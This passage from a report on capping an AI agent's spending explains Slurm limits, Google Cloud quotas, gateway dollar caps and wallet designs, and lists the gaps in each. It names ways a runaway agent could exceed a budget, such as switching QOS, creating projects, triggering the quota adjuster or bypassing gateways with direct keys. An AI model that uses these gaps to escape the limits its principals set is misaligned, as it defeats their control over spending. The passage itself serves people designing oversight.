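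This arrangement still needs a reliable sweep and a daily cap from the wallet provider, because without the cap the agent could spend $500 a day. But the total no longer depends on counting payments correctly, so the arrangement is a good backup for a software budget.

### Limits on a computing cluster

On a cluster that Slurm manages, each job requests a number of processors and a time limit, then waits until Slurm starts it. *Resource Limits*, documentation from Slurm's developer SchedMD, describes limits on the processors in use, the processor time used so far and the time committed to jobs already running.

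| Setting | What it caps | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| GrpTRES | Processors in use at one time | New jobs wait |
| GrpTRESRunMins | Processor-minutes committed to running jobs | New jobs wait |
| GrpTRESMins | Processor-minutes used by past and present jobs | Slurm kills running jobs and starts no new ones |

TRES stands for trackable resources, which also include memory and graphics processors. "Grp" means that the limit covers a group. If the agent's ten helpers have user accounts under one group account, they share its limits, and creating more helpers doesn't give them more processors.

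Suppose the agent in the worked example uses a cluster that charges $2 per processor-hour. Its $3,000 buys 1,500 processor-hours, or 90,000 processor-minutes, so the administrator sets GrpTRESMins at 90,000. He also sets GrpTRES at 50 processors and GrpTRESRunMins at 30,000 minutes. The agent then submits five jobs one after another:

| Job | Processors | Time limit | Minutes it would commit | Result | Processors in use | Minutes committed |
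|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 hours | 12,000 | Starts | 20 | 12,000 |
| B | 20 | 10 hours | 12,000 | Starts | 40 | 24,000 |
| C | 20 | 2 hours | 2,400 | Waits, because it would bring the total to 60 processors | 40 | 24,000 |
| D | 10 | 15 hours | 9,000 | Waits, because it would bring the commitments to 33,000 minutes | 40 | 24,000 |
| E | 10 | 5 hours | 3,000 | Starts | 50 | 27,000 |

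Job D has to wait even though ten processors are free. The cap on committed time stops the agent from tying up its processors for days, much as counting commitments stops it from signing ten server contracts at once. If all 50 processors are busy, the 30,000-minute cap allows an average of ten hours each.

GrpTRES is a holding limit. Fifty processors can use at most 72,000 processor-minutes a day, so the budget lasts for at least 30 hours.

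GrpTRESMins can waste work. Suppose the account has used 84,000 minutes, nothing is running, and the agent submits a job for 20 processors with a ten-hour time limit. By default, Slurm starts the job and kills it after five hours, when the account reaches its limit of 90,000 minutes. If the job hasn't saved its results, the agent loses 100 processor-hours, worth $200.

An option called "safe" prevents this by starting a job only if the remaining budget covers its full time limit. The ten-hour job would wait, but a four-hour version could start immediately because it would need at most 4,800 minutes. This is the reserve-execute-settle method, with the time limit determining the amount reserved.

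Under the safe option, Slurm won't kill a running job for exceeding a limit, even if the administrator has lowered the limit since the job started. To stop a runaway agent, the administrator has to cancel its jobs. Deleting the agent's association, the database record that links it to its account, cancels them all at once.

### When recorded usage decays

A Slurm administrator can set a half-life for recorded usage, so that the processor time counted against an account gradually falls by half over each such period. An agent that has used all 90,000 minutes of its GrpTRESMins limit and then stops will have 45,000 available again after one half-life. With this decay, GrpTRESMins works as a form of rate limit rather than a cumulative budget.

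The resulting rate follows from a short calculation. Let U be the recorded usage, u the rate at which the agent uses processor time, and h the half-life. Recorded usage rises with new use and falls in proportion to its own size:

dU/dt = u − λU, where λ = ln 2 / h

Adding this up over a period of length T gives the agent's actual use:

actual use = U(T) − U(0) + λ × (average U) × T

Recorded usage can't exceed the budget B or fall below zero, so

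actual use ≤ B + λBT

This has the same form as the token bucket's bound, b + rτ. The agent can use the whole budget in a burst and then continue at a rate of λB for as long as the account exists. The table gives the bound for a budget of 1,500 processor-hours, ignoring the other limits.

| Half-life | Rate the agent can sustain | Most in 30 days | Most in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 149 hours a day | 5,956 hours | 55,714 hours |
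| 30 days | 35 hours a day | 2,540 hours | 14,150 hours |
| No decay | None | 1,500 hours | 1,500 hours |

If past usage decays with a half-life of seven days, the agent can use almost four times its budget during the 30-day task. Decay suits a university cluster, where researchers come back every month and nobody wants to lock them out forever, but not a principal who wants to cap a task at $3,000.

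The administrator can also have Slurm reset recorded usage at regular intervals. The budget then applies separately to each interval, so the agent can use up to 3,000 processor-hours just before and after a reset if it has enough processors.

To keep a true total, he can put the limit on a quality of service (QOS), a named set of rules for running jobs, and give it the NoDecay flag. The agent then gets at most 1,500 hours unless somebody resets the total. But the budget covers only jobs that run under that QOS, so if the agent can use another one, it can continue there.

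Some settings can also leave work uncounted. For example, jobs under a QOS with a usage factor of zero add nothing to recorded usage. SchedMD also warns that a user limited to one graphics processor of a particular type may get two of that type by requesting two without naming a type. Administrators can prevent this with a script that rejects requests without a type. They also have to turn on enforcement of limits on associations, which Slurm doesn't enforce by default.

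### Cloud quotas

In Google Cloud, an allocation quota limits how much of a resource a customer can have, for example 100 virtual machines. A rate quota limits how fast the customer can use a resource, for example 1,000 requests a day. A concurrent quota limits how many long operations, some of which take an hour, can run at once.

A request that would exceed a quota usually fails. If a customer has 99 machines and asks for ten more under a quota of 100, the whole request fails, even though there is room for one. The customer must first delete nine machines to get the ten. If the request exceeds a rate quota, the customer only has to wait until the quota resets. Daily quotas reset at midnight Pacific Time.

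Allocation quotas don't cap total use, and they count resources instead of dollars. A principal who uses one to control spending therefore has to restrict the type of machine as well.

Most quotas apply separately to each project, so an agent that can create projects can get more machines, though Google Cloud also limits how many projects each user or service account can create. Some quotas cover a whole folder or organisation and count every project inside it, so creating more projects there doesn't raise the limit for those resources. If a quota allows 100 machines in each region, an agent can have 1,000 across ten regions unless a global quota prevents it.

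Google Cloud also offers a quota adjuster, which automatically requests a higher quota when a customer's usage approaches the current one. Automated systems evaluate most such requests, so a runaway agent could trigger an increase without any person approving it. The adjuster is convenient for a growing website, but a principal who relies on a quota to restrain an agent should leave it off and prevent the agent from requesting increases itself.

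### Hard stops and alerts

Quotas mainly protect the cloud provider's capacity. Model providers, and the gateways that pass customers' requests to them, have added dollar limits. Some of these limits stop the agent, and others only send a message.

Fastly's *Cap what your team spends on AI with AI Runtime Control* gives an example in which a customer gives each engineer a separate key and sets an alert at $300 a month and a block at $400. At $300, the account's most senior users receive an email, and requests continue. At $400, the key stops working until the next month, unless someone raises or removes the limit.

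The spending rate determines how long they have between the alert and the block. At $20 a working day, they have five working days, but if an agent spends $200 an hour, they have half an hour. Fastly also recommends a rate limit and gives 500 requests a minute as an example. At five cents a request, that still allows $25 a minute, so an unspent $400 budget could run out in 16 minutes.

In June, Cloudflare (2026) introduced daily, weekly and monthly dollar limits. The periods can be fixed or rolling, and the gateway blocks further requests by default when spending reaches the limit. Alerts were still in development, so a team might not learn it had reached its limit until work stopped. Cloudflare was also testing authenticated identities for agents, which would let a company restrict one faulty agent without interrupting the others.

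Among model providers, Anthropic's monthly cap is a hard stop. The budget alerts available to the Mexican company with the stolen Gemini key would have warned it without stopping the spending. At the rate the thief was spending, he or she would have spent another $13,700 if an alert had gone unread for eight hours overnight.

With an alert, the delay depends on how quickly someone responds. A hard stop also has a delay, because requests already in progress can push usage past the limit, but it is usually much shorter.

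### The designs compared

The table summarises the limits that each design documents for an agent.

| Design | Holding limit | Spending-rate limit | Cumulative budget | Who or what enforces it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle agent wallet | None | Dollars per day, week and month | None | The wallet provider | Old approvals remain usable |
| Fireblocks | Only through careful funding | Dollars per hour or day | None | The wallet provider, before signing | Top-ups renew the money |
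| MetaMask permission | None | Periodic or streaming amount | Fixed total | Smart contracts | A new permission brings a new budget |
| MetaMask server wallet | None | Dollars per rolling 24 hours | None | The wallet service and the user | Some signatures don't count |
| Slurm | Processors in use | Processor time, if usage decays | Processor time, with NoDecay | The scheduler | Another QOS may have time left |
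| Google Cloud quotas | Machines and other resources | Requests per minute or day | None | The cloud provider | They don't count dollars |
| Cloudflare gateway | None | Dollars per day, week or month | None | The gateway | Requests can go around it |
| Fastly gateway | None | Dollars per month, requests or tokens | None | The gateway | Requests can go around it |

All of these designs enforce their limits outside the model, and most put the check in a service that the agent has to use anyway. The gateways are weaker because an agent that obtains a key directly from a model provider can bypass them, so the principal has to keep such keys away from the agent.

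Limits that renew are much more common than lifetime budgets. One likely reason is that companies plan their spending by the month and expect their software to keep running. A fixed total budget suits an agent with a 30-day task better, but only the MetaMask permission and Slurm's NoDecay setting support one without extra accounts.

The holding limits in the table all apply to things the agent uses and gives back, such as processors and virtual machines. Providers have a reason to limit these, since another customer may be waiting for them. They have less reason to limit how much money a customer leaves in a wallet.

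Each service also counts only its own spending. If the agent in the worked example has a wallet, a cluster account and a gateway key, and the principal sets a $3,000 monthly limit on each, the agent can spend $9,000 in a month without exceeding any of them. To keep the total to $3,000, he has to divide that amount among the three services, just as an agent has to divide its budget among its helpers. He might put $1,500 in the wallet's budget, allow $1,000 of cluster time and leave $500 for the gateway.
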